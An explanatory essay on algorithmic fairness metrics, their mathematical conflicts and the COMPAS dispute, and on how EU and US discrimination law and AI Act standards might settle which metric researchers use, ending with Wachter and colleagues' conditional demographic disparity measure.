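# Whether regulation will tell AI fairness researchers what fairness requires

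## Fairness measures, discrimination law and technical standards

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science in which researchers try to find, measure and reduce the ways AI systems disadvantage groups of people. The systems they study mostly sort people, for example by shortlisting job applicants, scoring borrowers, or estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Over about a decade, researchers have devised many fairness metrics, each a number that compares how a system treats different groups or the errors it makes about them. They have not agreed on how to choose among these metrics, and some now look to legislators, courts and standards bodies to make the choice, or at least to narrow it.

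*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the usual routine, in which a developer picks a metric, computes it as a single number on test data, and compares that number with a fixed threshold. This routine includes no method for choosing the metric or the threshold. The interview study *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) found no shared understanding of fairness among AI practitioners, many of whom relied on general performance figures or measured nothing. Developers can also choose whichever metric makes a system look fair, as Meding (2025) notes in *It's complicated*, and researchers call this "fairness hacking". A practitioner might well want a lawyer to say what value a metric must have for a system to comply, a question that Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) imagine in *Algorithmic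 Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*.

### Three metrics

Suppose an employer uses a tool to shortlist applicants from two groups, a and b. Let A be an applicant's group, with Ŷ = 1 if the tool shortlists the applicant and Y = 1 if the applicant is truly suited to the job.

*Demographic parity* holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

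The formula for demographic parity does not include Y, whether an applicant is suited to the job. If the tool shortlists 30% of the men, it must shortlist 30% of the women, however many of each are suited. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made two objections. First, an employer could satisfy the formula by picking qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other at the same rate, which can happen unintentionally when the developer has little data on the second group. Second, if the share of suited applicants differs between the groups, a tool that shortlisted all the suited applicants and no one else would fail.

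Their alternative was *equalised odds*, which holds when each group has the same true positive rate (the share of suited applicants whom the tool shortlists) and the same false positive rate (the share of unsuited applicants whom it shortlists):

$$TPR_a = TPR_b \quad \text{and} \quad FPR_a = FPR_b$$

Here, for either group g, the two rates are:

$$TPR_g = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=g), \qquad FPR_g = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=g)$$

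A tool that never errs always passes.

*Predictive parity* turns the condition round. It holds when a favourable prediction is right equally often in each group:

$$PPV_a = PPV_b, \quad \text{where} \quad PPV_g = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=g)$$

Statisticians call the quantity on each side the positive predictive value, or PPV. It matters to a recruiter reading the shortlist because it is the chance that a shortlisted person can do the job. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) associate equalised odds with the standpoint of the person being assessed, who wants to know a suited applicant's chance of being shortlisted, and predictive parity with that of the person deciding.

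They also draw attention to Y, which stands for the truth in a formula but in a dataset is a record that somebody made, such as a manager's appraisal or a police arrest. If managers have long underrated women, a tool that reproduces their appraisals perfectly will satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity while continuing to underrate women. Demographic parity ignores the record, so it is easier to defend in such a case. It is harder to defend in medicine, where clinicians have no reason to want equal rates of diagnosis for a disease that is more common in one sex. The strength of the objection that demographic parity would reject a perfect tool therefore depends on how far one trusts the data that define "perfect".

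### Why the metrics conflict

In most real settings, a developer has to choose among the three metrics because it is mathematically impossible to satisfy them all at once. The constraint depends on the base rate, p, which is the share of a group that actually has the outcome the tool predicts.

Start with the people whom the tool rightly shortlists. As a share of the whole group they come to p × TPR, where TPR is the true positive rate. The PPV fixes how many wrongly shortlisted people accompany each of them, namely (1 − PPV)/PPV. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly shortlisted as a share of the group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of the group that is unsuited, gives the false positive rate:

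$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR$$

Chouldechova (2017) set out this relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writing TPR as one minus the false negative rate. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. With PPV and TPR both at 0.8, a base rate of 0.5 gives a false positive rate of 0.20, and a base rate of 0.2 gives 0.05.

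In head counts, the same example has 1,000 applicants from each group, of whom 500 are suited in group a and 200 in group b. The tool finds 80% of the suited applicants in both groups.

| | Shortlisted | Of whom suited | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Group b, with predictive parity | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Group b, with equalised odds | 320 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
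| Group b, with demographic parity | 500 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

Under predictive parity, an unsuited applicant from group a is four times as likely to be shortlisted as one from group b. Equalising the error rates removes that difference, but then half of the people shortlisted from group b are unsuited, compared with a fifth from group a. A recruiter who notices this will start to discount the group b names. Equal shortlisting rates make the gap between the unsuited shares even larger.

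Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict for a related reason. A group's shortlisting rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap between their shortlisting rates is therefore the difference in their base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). That gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the tool shortlists suited and unsuited people at the same rate, which would make it useless. This holds for yes-or-no decisions. Grazioso and colleagues show that both measures can be met, under very specific conditions, when a system sorts people into more than two categories.

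The conflict became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A "positive" prediction here is a high-risk label, which is the harmful outcome for the defendant. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend had been labelled high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that the label was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and showed that both sides could be right. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among the black defendants and 39% among the white. With those rates, the formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants even if PPV and TPR are equal across the groups. TPR was also higher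 for black defendants, which widened the gap. Raising the cutoff for "high risk", as some critics of ProPublica had suggested, did not remove the gap.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a label. They considered three conditions. The first, calibration, requires that the probabilities be accurate within each group, so that, for example, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk turn out positive. The second requires that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who turn out negative. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or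 nearly equal base rates. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a human judge as well as a machine.

Better engineering cannot remove the conflict unless it achieves perfect prediction. Kleinberg and his co-authors declined to recommend a way of settling it, and Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) likewise treats the choice of criterion as both a philosophical and a mathematical problem. If mathematicians cannot make the choice, the next question is whether lawmakers already have.

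### Discrimination in EU law

"Fairness" is not a specific legal term, as Meding points out, and the nearest legal concept is non-discrimination. Judges who apply it start from a person or group with a complaint, a protected characteristic (a trait, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which the law forbids discrimination), and a particular decision or rule, rather than from a metric.

Most EU discrimination law is in four directives, which set minimum standards that each member state must implement through national law and may exceed. In employment, the directives cover discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services, they cover only racial or ethnic origin and sex, so a credit model that disadvantages older borrowers falls outside the directives, though national law may cover it. Neither list includes income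 or social background.

The core definitions are nearly identical across the directives. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), usually known as the Race Equality Directive, sets them out in Article 2. **Direct discrimination** means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. The other person may be hypothetical, so it is enough that the employer would have treated somebody else better. The clearest example is a shortlisting tool that takes ethnic origin as an input and marks some applicants down for it. The employer's good intentions are irrelevant because the claimant does not have to prove intent.

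Direct discrimination can rarely be justified. The main exception is for jobs where the characteristic is a "genuine and determining occupational requirement", and even then the aim must be legitimate and the requirement proportionate. The rules are more lenient for age. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), on equal treatment in employment, lets member states permit differences of treatment by age if the aim is legitimate, such as helping young people into work, and the means are appropriate and necessary.

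**Indirect discrimination** occurs where an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the person applying it can justify it objectively. A minimum height for police recruits, for example, excludes far more women than men without mentioning sex. This form of discrimination matters most for AI because deleting sex or ethnic origin from the data seldom keeps it out of a model. Other features, alone or in combination, often allow the model to predict it. Hardt and his co-authors called such features "redundant encodings". European judges treat the use of a few proxies, most clearly pregnancy, as direct discrimination because these proxies are so closely tied to the characteristic.

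Under the fixed test for *objective justification*, the employer must have a legitimate aim, and the rule must be an appropriate and necessary means of achieving it. For the shortlisting tool, the aim might be to find people who can do the job. The tool would be appropriate if it identifies them, but not necessary if the employer could find them equally well by a method that disadvantaged the group less. Weerts and colleagues describe this last point as the one rule that stands out in an otherwise case-by-case assessment, in which judges weigh how serious the harm is against how legitimate the aim is.

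A rejected applicant usually knows very little about how the employer's software works. The rules on proof partly address this problem. The applicant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, which lawyers call a prima facie case. The burden then shifts to the employer to prove that there was no breach. The applicant can use statistics to establish the initial facts but does not have to. In the preamble to the race directive, the Council of the European Union noted that national rules may allow claimants to establish indirect discrimination by any means, including statistical evidence.

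A claimant can offer a fairness metric as the start of a prima facie case of indirect discrimination, for example by showing that a hiring tool shortlists 50% of one ethnic group and 20% of another. The legal definition also covers a disadvantage that a rule *would* produce, so Grazioso and colleagues infer that an auditor can look for indirect discrimination before anyone has suffered harm. But a metric does not decide the case. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring systems, notes that a court may find discrimination in the outcomes of a system that looks fair on a given metric, and that a real disadvantage may be lawful because the employer can justify it.

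### The American pair

Direct and indirect discrimination in EU law correspond only loosely to *disparate treatment* and *disparate impact* in US law, though researchers often equate them. Direct discrimination is broader because, unlike disparate treatment, it does not require discriminatory intent. An employer who uses ethnic origin in a model without wishing to harm anyone may have discriminated directly under EU law without meeting the US test.

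Disparate impact, like indirect discrimination, concerns neutral practices with unequal effects. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, a claim has traditionally had three steps (Knappenberger 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News). The plaintiff first shows that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer then answers that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. In the EU, the employer has to address alternatives as part of showing that the rule was necessary. Statistics also matter more in American litigation. According to Weerts and her co-authors, evidence in EU cases is much more contextual and seldom rests on statistical comparison. A method designed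 around US case law may therefore be of limited use to a European court.

The federal government is also attacking the American concept of disparate impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the employment guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional, and that liability should reach only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". That reading would bring disparate impact much closer to disparate treatment. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported that the department has since stopped treating unintentional disparities in schools as discrimination. The agency that enforces Title VII has sent a proposal to withdraw its guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. None of this amends the statute,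 and courts may disagree with the Justice Department, but a researcher who bases a metric on American doctrine is relying on law that may change.

### How EU product law works

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026. Much of it is product safety law, unlike the discrimination directives, and follows the model the EU uses for toys and medical devices. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring by governments. Among the systems it allows, the heaviest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Providers of high-risk systems must examine data for possible biases, but the Act does not define "bias".

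Under this model, which EU lawyers call the New Legislative Framework, legislators write the requirements in broad terms and leave the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asks the European standardisation organisations, for AI chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to draft the standards, and committees of experts work out procedures and tests that companies can follow. A finished standard counts as a *harmonised standard* once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that meets it gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities presume the system also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use them must show by other means that its system complies, without the presumption. Before selling a system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which it may carry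 out alone for some products but which requires an outside body for others.

People who want guidance on fairness metrics watch the standards committees closely because, if a committee wrote a particular metric and threshold into a harmonised standard, most providers would probably adopt them. Any other course would be riskier and more expensive. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had been published and that the rest were still in development.

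The presumption covers only the requirements of the AI Act to which the standard corresponds. For most high-risk systems, those requirements concern the data that go into the system more than the decisions it produces. Meding concludes that ordinary discrimination law may still apply to the decisions. A provider could follow every relevant standard and benefit from the presumption, and an employer who bought the tool could still lose a discrimination case over the people it rejected.

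## The case that regulation will give researchers common ground

Many fairness researchers have expected regulation to make their work easier. The fullest record of that expectation is *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* by Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024), who interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe in 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. Most thought regulation would benefit their research.

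### Ten interviews in 2022

All ten interviewees held a doctorate in computer science, had led at least one research project and worked on fair AI, though for some it was a sideline. Four worked in Germany, two in the United Kingdom, and one each in Greece, the Netherlands, Italy and Belgium. Most collaborated on one EU-funded project on interdisciplinary methods for fair AI, which also included this study. The interviewers had noticed that computer science dominated the project's output, and they wanted to know what kept computer scientists from taking up the social questions that the field's critics kept raising. Regulation was one of several topics in the interviews.

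The paper identifies the interviewees only by number. R1, a senior researcher at a German laboratory, wanted "some common ground where you can stand on, and these are standards". R8, a professor in Italy, suggested that standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) should control and audit the development of AI, and that people harmed by AI systems should receive compensation. He also wanted a general reporting system where people who thought an AI system had disadvantaged them could denounce it and put their case on record.

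R1 wanted a standard that would tell researchers what to aim at, while R8 wanted compensation and a complaints register, which can put pressure on companies without an agreed metric. An auditor would still need something to audit against.

The interviewees knew regulation mainly through their project partners, which were often banks, credit agencies and insurers. Fairness researchers rely on these partners for money, realistic problems and, above all, data about people. R8 said a company's interest in fairness techniques came from the law, and he compared it to privacy, where twenty years earlier "nobody cared about privacy issues until the regulations came out". R7, a professor in the Netherlands, was building risk models with an insurance company that wanted to be ready in case legislation came, and even to "steer the discussion". As far as R7 could see, the insurer did not consider its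 existing practice unfair.

The prospect of a law had therefore already brought these researchers partners, though not ones who shared their aims. A company that only wants to comply will pay for research up to the point of compliance, and a company that hopes to influence the rules has a reason to favour whichever metric its models already pass. Partners also limit what researchers can build. R8 described a project with a bank in which the researchers could have developed separate models for predicting default within six months, within a year and so on, but did not because the bank's budget could not pay for building and maintaining several models.

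Interviews with ten people, found through the directory of one project's network, can show that the hope exists and how people reason about it, but not how common it is. Fahimi and colleagues give no count for the "majority" who expected benefits, and they quote only R1 and R8 in support. They also warn that people in interviews tend to rationalise past events. The date matters too, because in 2022, two years before the EU adopted the AI Act, a researcher could still imagine that the final text, or the standards under it, would contain whatever the field was missing.

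### Fairness as a doable problem

Fahimi and colleagues explain the wish for standards with an idea from the sociology of science. In a 1987 study of cancer research, Joan Fujimura argued that a scientific problem is *doable* only when three levels of work fit together. The experiment is a set of tasks, such as training a model and measuring its errors. The laboratory is where people carry out those tasks, with its staff, skills, equipment and budget. The social world is everyone whose demands affect the work, including other scientists, funders, companies and regulators. If a laboratory can run an experiment but nobody outside will fund it, publish it or use the result, the problem is not doable.

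Making the levels fit together takes *articulation work*, which means planning, negotiating, coordinating and adjusting. Sociologists distinguish it from production work, such as running experiments and analysing data. Fujimura found that spare resources and a clear division of labour reduce articulation work. Uncertainty increases it, because people who cannot plan have to keep rearranging things.

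Suppose a doctoral student wants to test a method for making a shortlisting tool fairer. The student needs an employer to share applicants' records, including their sex or ethnic origin. The employer may want equal shortlisting rates, because rejected applicants would notice a gap in those rates first, while reviewers at a machine learning conference may expect equalised odds. If the groups have different base rates, no useful tool can satisfy both. The student must then persuade one side to accept the other's metric, or run the study once with each metric and explain why the results disagree. If a regulator had named one metric, the student, the employer and the reviewers could all have started from it.

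In one respect fairness has already become doable. R1 remembered searching the web for "fair analytics" in the early years and finding only a job fair, and R7 remembered a "relatively tough period" of trying to convince other computer scientists that the subject mattered. Datasets and metrics helped to convince them. A researcher could train a classifier on a biased dataset, show that it disadvantaged a subgroup, measure the disadvantage, and publish a method that reduced it. Developers then packaged the metrics into toolkits that companies could apply to their own systems.

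But the number of fairness metrics grew, and nobody had the authority to choose among them. As R1 put it, "Everyone has a different understanding of what is fair and what is not". Without standards or agreed benchmarks, researchers had to work out a separate solution with each partner. Fahimi and colleagues therefore interpret the call for standards partly as a request for guidance on how to make fairness a doable problem.

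I would not read that as a criticism of the researchers, who have grants that run for three to five years and staff to keep employed. But a standard could make fairness doable by naming almost any metric, even a poor one, as long as everyone accepted it. Researchers who have waited years for a target may not be eager to reopen the question of whether the metric is a good one.

Fahimi and colleagues also have a doubt about standards. They suggest that fairness may work as a *boundary object*, sociologists' term for something that groups can cooperate on while understanding it differently. A computer scientist, a lawyer and a campaigner can work together on fair hiring without first agreeing on a definition. A standard that fixed the meaning could hinder this cooperation, because anyone who understood fairness differently would have less to contribute.

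Their alternative is closer alignment among researchers, regulators, companies and marginalised communities. For example, project proposals could set aside time and staff for proper user studies, and universities could reconsider which publications count as success. This might help researchers like R1, who said in his interview that he had tested an algorithm on his colleagues because recruiting its intended users would have taken too much organising.

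The doubt is plausible, but Fahimi and colleagues offer it only as a possibility and report no case in which a standard divided collaborators. Their alternative, bringing four groups with unequal power into agreement, also requires a great deal of articulation work, which researchers already lack. In the meantime, the doctoral student has no metric to report.

### Why the law might do better than researchers

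One argument for this hope is that the mathematics leaves a choice among values, and computer scientists have no special standing to make that choice for other people. Selbst and co-authors, whom Fahimi and colleagues quote, observed that researchers who define the "best" approach to fairness also implicitly decide which problems and social groups matter. Elected lawmakers can make the same decision in public, and voters can replace them. R9, a professor in Belgium, thought that computer scientists should concentrate on accuracy and distortions in the data and leave "political" questions alone, which works only if somebody else answers those questions.

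The argument applies when legislators choose the fairness metric themselves. If they write "fair" into a statute and leave the metric to a committee of experts, it is much less clear that the committee inherits their authority.

*Open-textured regulatory obligations for AI* (Reed, 2022) adds an engineering argument from a lawyer's point of view. The law requires people to act fairly or reasonably without defining either word. It explains the duty through examples, and judges decide afterwards whether somebody met it. Human decision-makers can work this way, but developers need to know what they are building before they build it. Reed concluded that computer scientists cannot produce systems that meet such duties without clearer definitions, and he set out to explain how lawmakers could write rules that developers can implement.

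In his early conclusions, Reed cautioned that a duty to reach fair decisions would need a very detailed list of factors, which would differ from one application to another. Developers might satisfy the list without understanding what fairness required, and no list would cover every unfair decision. As one alternative, he proposed a duty to use care and skill in trying to achieve fair decisions, with guidelines that regulators update regularly. Researchers would then know what a careful developer is supposed to do, though not necessarily what value a metric should have.

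A shared target would also make results comparable. If one team cuts the gap in shortlisting rates between men and women from 20 percentage points to 5, and another cuts the gap in true positive rates from 15 points to 4, nobody can tell from those figures which method is better. Each method may have widened the gap that the other team measured. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues, 2022), a position paper with funding from the same EU project, suggests that a standard procedure for choosing a definition could make the choice simpler and help developers document it. Audits might then become cheaper.

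They also recognize that setting a standard is difficult. Anyone writing one during the COMPAS dispute would have had to side with either ProPublica or Northpointe. Even a simple rule can be wrong for a particular place. Their hypothetical example is a rule that schools must admit equal numbers of men and women, applied in a place that many people of one sex have left because of work or war. They recommend standards that allow local adjustment, so that such a place could set a different ratio. This is sensible, but every adjustment returns some of the choice to people who wanted regulators to make it, and a standard loose enough to fit every setting would give researchers little common ground.

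The last argument is about money, data and demand, and it rests on the precedent R8 had in mind. Brookings' *Fairness in machine learning* cites a UK government report on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which found that most of the European businesses surveyed had invested more in cybersecurity as a result of complying. For machine learning, Brookings recommends combining regulation, which would set a compulsory minimum, with standards, which would supply the detail and are usually quicker to write and easier to adopt across borders. Law can also make more data available to developers, as in the Commission's draft AI Act, which included an exception letting providers process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems.

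The privacy precedent is less helpful on definitions. The GDPR requires companies to process personal data fairly but, as Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues point out, doesn't define fair processing. Businesses spent more on security anyway. A law can therefore create demand for a field's work without settling its central concept, and AI regulation may do the same for fairness research.

### What researchers and practitioners say now

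Studies from 2025 and 2026 give incomplete evidence of how widely people share the hope that regulation will give researchers common ground. None directly surveyed a representative group of fairness researchers about it.

Some academics still asked for guidance after the AI Act was adopted. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and Bhatia (2025) complained that the Act contained no quantifiable fairness metrics. They recommended a more tailored regulatory framework and called for standardised industry practice to supply the detail that broad rules omit. Their proposal cannot show what other researchers think, but they wanted the same thing R1 had wanted three years earlier, before the Act was adopted.

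In *From Awareness to Action*, Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab (2026) report a survey of 73 people in the Netherlands whose work involved both machine learning and public health. The survey ran from February to August 2025. While 84% of respondents would accept a small or moderate loss of accuracy for the sake of fairness, 58% said that their projects defined fairness minimally or not at all, and only ten used fairness metrics to assess bias. Many were therefore willing to pursue fairness but lacked a clear definition of it, which is roughly the problem that a standard is supposed to solve.

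Other answers make the remedy look less certain. Forty per cent knew that fairness frameworks existed but did not know the details, and 37% did not keep up with the subject at all. Another document could easily go unread too, unless somebody checked whether researchers followed it. Legal or regulatory challenges were an obstacle to using machine learning for 41%, but the question was about machine learning in general, so we cannot tell whether they wanted clearer rules or fewer. Altamirano and colleagues recommend oversight and standards, but as longer-term measures. They would start with research groups, which could write a definition of fairness into the design of each project and train their own staff.

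Software practitioners seem to think about the law even less. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners with projects in 23 countries. They left the word "fairness" out of their recruitment messages to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. Sixteen of the 26 excluded fairness when they weighed performance, usability and deadlines. One researcher called it "a cherry on top of the cake", and a data science manager said it would lose priority "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement". A machine learning developer had faced no trade-off because nobody had required fairness.

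The practitioners barely mentioned law or regulation in these interviews, apart from a few remarks about ethics approval and regulatory documents. The research questions did not cover law, so this is weak evidence. The practitioners complained about unclear definitions, but the main problem they describe is a lack of demand. They work on fairness when a client insists. A legal duty could make more clients insist, which supports R8's expectation, but there is little sign that these practitioners were waiting for legislators to choose a fairness metric for them.

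American lending shows what happens when the duty is long-standing, since federal law has prohibited discrimination in credit for about fifty years and regulators examine lenders whether or not they suspect a breach. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Every interviewee at a lender subject to these laws described a dedicated fair lending unit, and almost all of them thought they had to test their models. One lawyer, who worried more about examinations than lawsuits, said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". A participant familiar with insurance had not seen regular testing for bias there and believed insurers would start only when somebody required it.

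This is much better evidence for the link between law and demand than the remarks of R7 and R8, because it comes from people inside the firms. It also suggests that inspection matters at least as much as the wording of the duty. But the demand has limits, because business executives can reject a fair lending team's advice and accept the legal risk. One engineer also said that lenders mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed content with that, although the law protects other characteristics.

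Fifty years of law have not given lenders a common metric. They measure disparities in different ways and apply different thresholds. One lender compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and considers the model low-risk if it does not make existing disparities worse. An interviewee complained that there were "still no metrics or no concrete, crispy, guidance" from regulators. Practice did become more uniform where a regulator endorsed a method. Lenders were nervous about collecting data on race, so many had no way to run their tests until the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a paper indicating that they could estimate race from surnames and addresses. That settled the technical question of how to tell which group a borrower belongs to, but the CFPB had not told lenders how large a disparity was acceptable.

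Some interviewees were eager for a number specifying how much predictive performance a lender should give up for a less discriminatory model. Modellers and fair lending staff currently argue over this question case by case, and one outside specialist called it "the source of half of my misery in life". Some firms used the uncertainty to justify doing the minimum, while a few fair lending teams used the freedom to adopt surprisingly progressive policies, which a fixed number might have discouraged.

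Regulators can also withdraw guidance. After Black and colleagues finished their interviews, the CFPB removed liability for disparate impact from its main regulation on equal credit. Courts have consistently found that the underlying statute prohibits disparate impact, so lenders may still be liable, but they can no longer rely on the regulator for that guidance.

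## The case that legal tests can be turned into measurements

If no regulator names a fairness metric, researchers can still try to derive one from existing discrimination law. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made the best-known attempt for EU law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020). They argue that no program can decide whether a system discriminates under EU law, but they also propose a statistic that every developer could compute and every court could use. These positions are compatible only if the statistic helps courts judge discrimination without settling the question, which is much less than many computer scientists would like.

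### Why a program cannot replace the judge

Wachter and her co-authors read decisions of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and of national courts to find out what a claimant has to show. They found few fixed rules. In a case about the shortlisting tool, a judge would have to decide whether the tool affects everyone who saw the advertisement, everyone who applied, or only the qualified applicants. The judge would also decide which groups to compare, which evidence to admit, and whether the gap is large enough to count as a "particular disadvantage". These decisions depend on the seriousness of the harm, on whether the group is a minority, and on national law, so courts in two member states can treat the same figures differently.

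Wachter and colleagues call this approach *contextual equality*. They regard it as a strength of EU law, because legislators wrote the directives in general terms so that courts could adapt them to local conditions. Weerts and colleagues later made a similar point when they wrote in a subtitle that the law "is not a decision tree".

A program needs all these answers in advance. A developer who supplies them takes over choices that, according to Wachter and colleagues, only judges and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to make. Letting developers choose would also make fairness hacking easier.

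They propose a statistic anyway because the judges' usual methods work badly on software. Courts have relied heavily on common sense. A judge can see without data that a ban on beards at work will exclude Sikh men, but a model that combines browsing habits, purchases and postcodes contains no such obvious rule. Judges have also handled complicated institutions by assessing each policy separately, which is much harder when a single model mixes all the features together. Claimants also lose the evidence that would first make them suspect discrimination. An employee can notice that only men get promoted, but an applicant whose CV the software filters out never sees the other CVs.

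Statistics may then be the only evidence available. Lawyers have long worried that relying on them would lead to a "battle of numbers", which the side with the better statisticians would win. If both sides started from the same figures, a claimant would need less money and expertise to take part. Wachter and colleagues say they want an early warning system, and *Co-designing for Compliance* also limits fairness metrics to spotting risks.

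### Conditional demographic disparity

Courts that did use statistics compared groups in two ways, usually without naming the test. Let D be the protected group's share of the people whom a rule disadvantages, and A its share of the people whom the rule favours. *Demographic disparity* exists when D is greater than A. A test that is harder for claimants to meet, which Wachter and colleagues call *negative dominance*, also requires the protected group to be a majority of the losers and a minority of the winners:

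$$D > 50\% > A$$

Many of the early cases concerned women, who were about half of the people affected. The two tests give the same result when the groups are equal in size, so the choice between them hardly mattered in those cases.

The choice between negative dominance and demographic disparity matters greatly for minorities. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 black employees, and a new rule disadvantages all 10 black employees. Under negative dominance, the company escapes suspicion if the rule also disadvantages 10 white employees, because black employees are then no longer a majority of those disadvantaged. Demographic disparity disappears only if the rule disadvantages all 100 white employees. The smaller a group is, the less negative dominance protects it. A company could exploit this by dividing women into small ethnic groups and showing that none of them forms a majority of the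 people it rejected.

Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend demographic disparity, which fits what they call the Court's "gold standard". In a 1999 case, the Court said the best approach is to compare the proportions of men and women who can and cannot satisfy a rule, though it has often not followed this approach. Demographic disparity can also be measured without a record of who was suited to the job, which helps because in many disputes no trustworthy record exists.

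But an overall gap can have an innocent explanation, so they add a condition, R, which stands for one or more attributes such as an applicant's grades or chosen department. The comparison then takes place among people who share those attributes:

$$A_R = P(\text{protected group} \mid \text{accepted}, R), \qquad D_R = P(\text{protected group} \mid \text{rejected}, R)$$

*Conditional demographic disparity*, or CDD, exists where D_R is greater than A_R. Computer scientists proposed the underlying test in 2013. Wachter and colleagues later used it to measure the size of a gap instead of to pass or fail a system.

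Suppose a university has two departments, each of which accepts men and women at the same rate. Department A has 80 male and 20 female applicants and accepts 60% of them. Department B has 20 male and 80 female applicants and accepts 20% of them.

| | Men accepted | Men rejected | Women accepted | Women rejected | Women's share of accepted | Women's share of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
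| Department A | 48 | 32 | 12 | 8 | 20% | 20% |
| Department B | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 80% | 80% |
| University | 52 | 48 | 28 | 72 | 35% | 60% |

Overall, the university accepts 52% of the men and 28% of the women. Women are 60% of the rejected applicants and 35% of the accepted ones, which is a large demographic disparity. Within each department, women's share of the rejected applicants equals their share of the accepted ones, so CDD is zero. The overall gap exists because most women applied to the department that rejects most of its applicants. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when an overall pattern disappears or reverses within subgroups.

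The two shares are equal exactly when a department accepts men and women at the same rate. A CDD of zero therefore means demographic parity within each department, which computer scientists usually call conditional demographic parity or conditional statistical parity.

The example simplifies a real episode at the University of California, Berkeley, where an associate dean feared a lawsuit over graduate admissions. Berkeley had accepted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. Statisticians found no department with a significant bias against women. Women had applied more often to competitive departments. In public data for six departments, women were 32% of the accepted applicants and 46% of the rejected. Wachter and colleagues averaged the departmental figures, weighted by the number of applicants, and found that women were 42% of the accepted and 40% of the rejected,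 a slight advantage.

They prefer these plain percentages to tests of statistical significance because, when a system judges millions of people, even differences too small to matter will be statistically significant. They also warn against searching every combination of attributes for a disparity, because some combinations will show one by chance.

The difference between a minority's share of accepted applicants and its share of rejected applicants also depends on the minority's size. If an employer accepts 50% of the majority and 20% of a minority, and the groups are the same size, the minority makes up about 29% of the accepted and 62% of the rejected. If the minority is only 1% of 10,000 applicants, the same acceptance rates produce shares of 0.4% and 1.6%. Someone who looks only at the difference may dismiss it because it is about one percentage point. Reporting acceptance rates beside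 the shares would prevent that mistake, which matters because the measure is meant to protect small groups.

### Is the department a legitimate condition?

A CDD of zero clears the university only if it is legitimate to condition on department. The university might argue that applicants choose their own subjects and that a department with few places has to reject most of them. A claimant might reply that the university decides how many places to fund, and has for years given fewer to the subjects that women choose. Both sides could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the university is accountable for the difference between departments, which the CDD does not measure.

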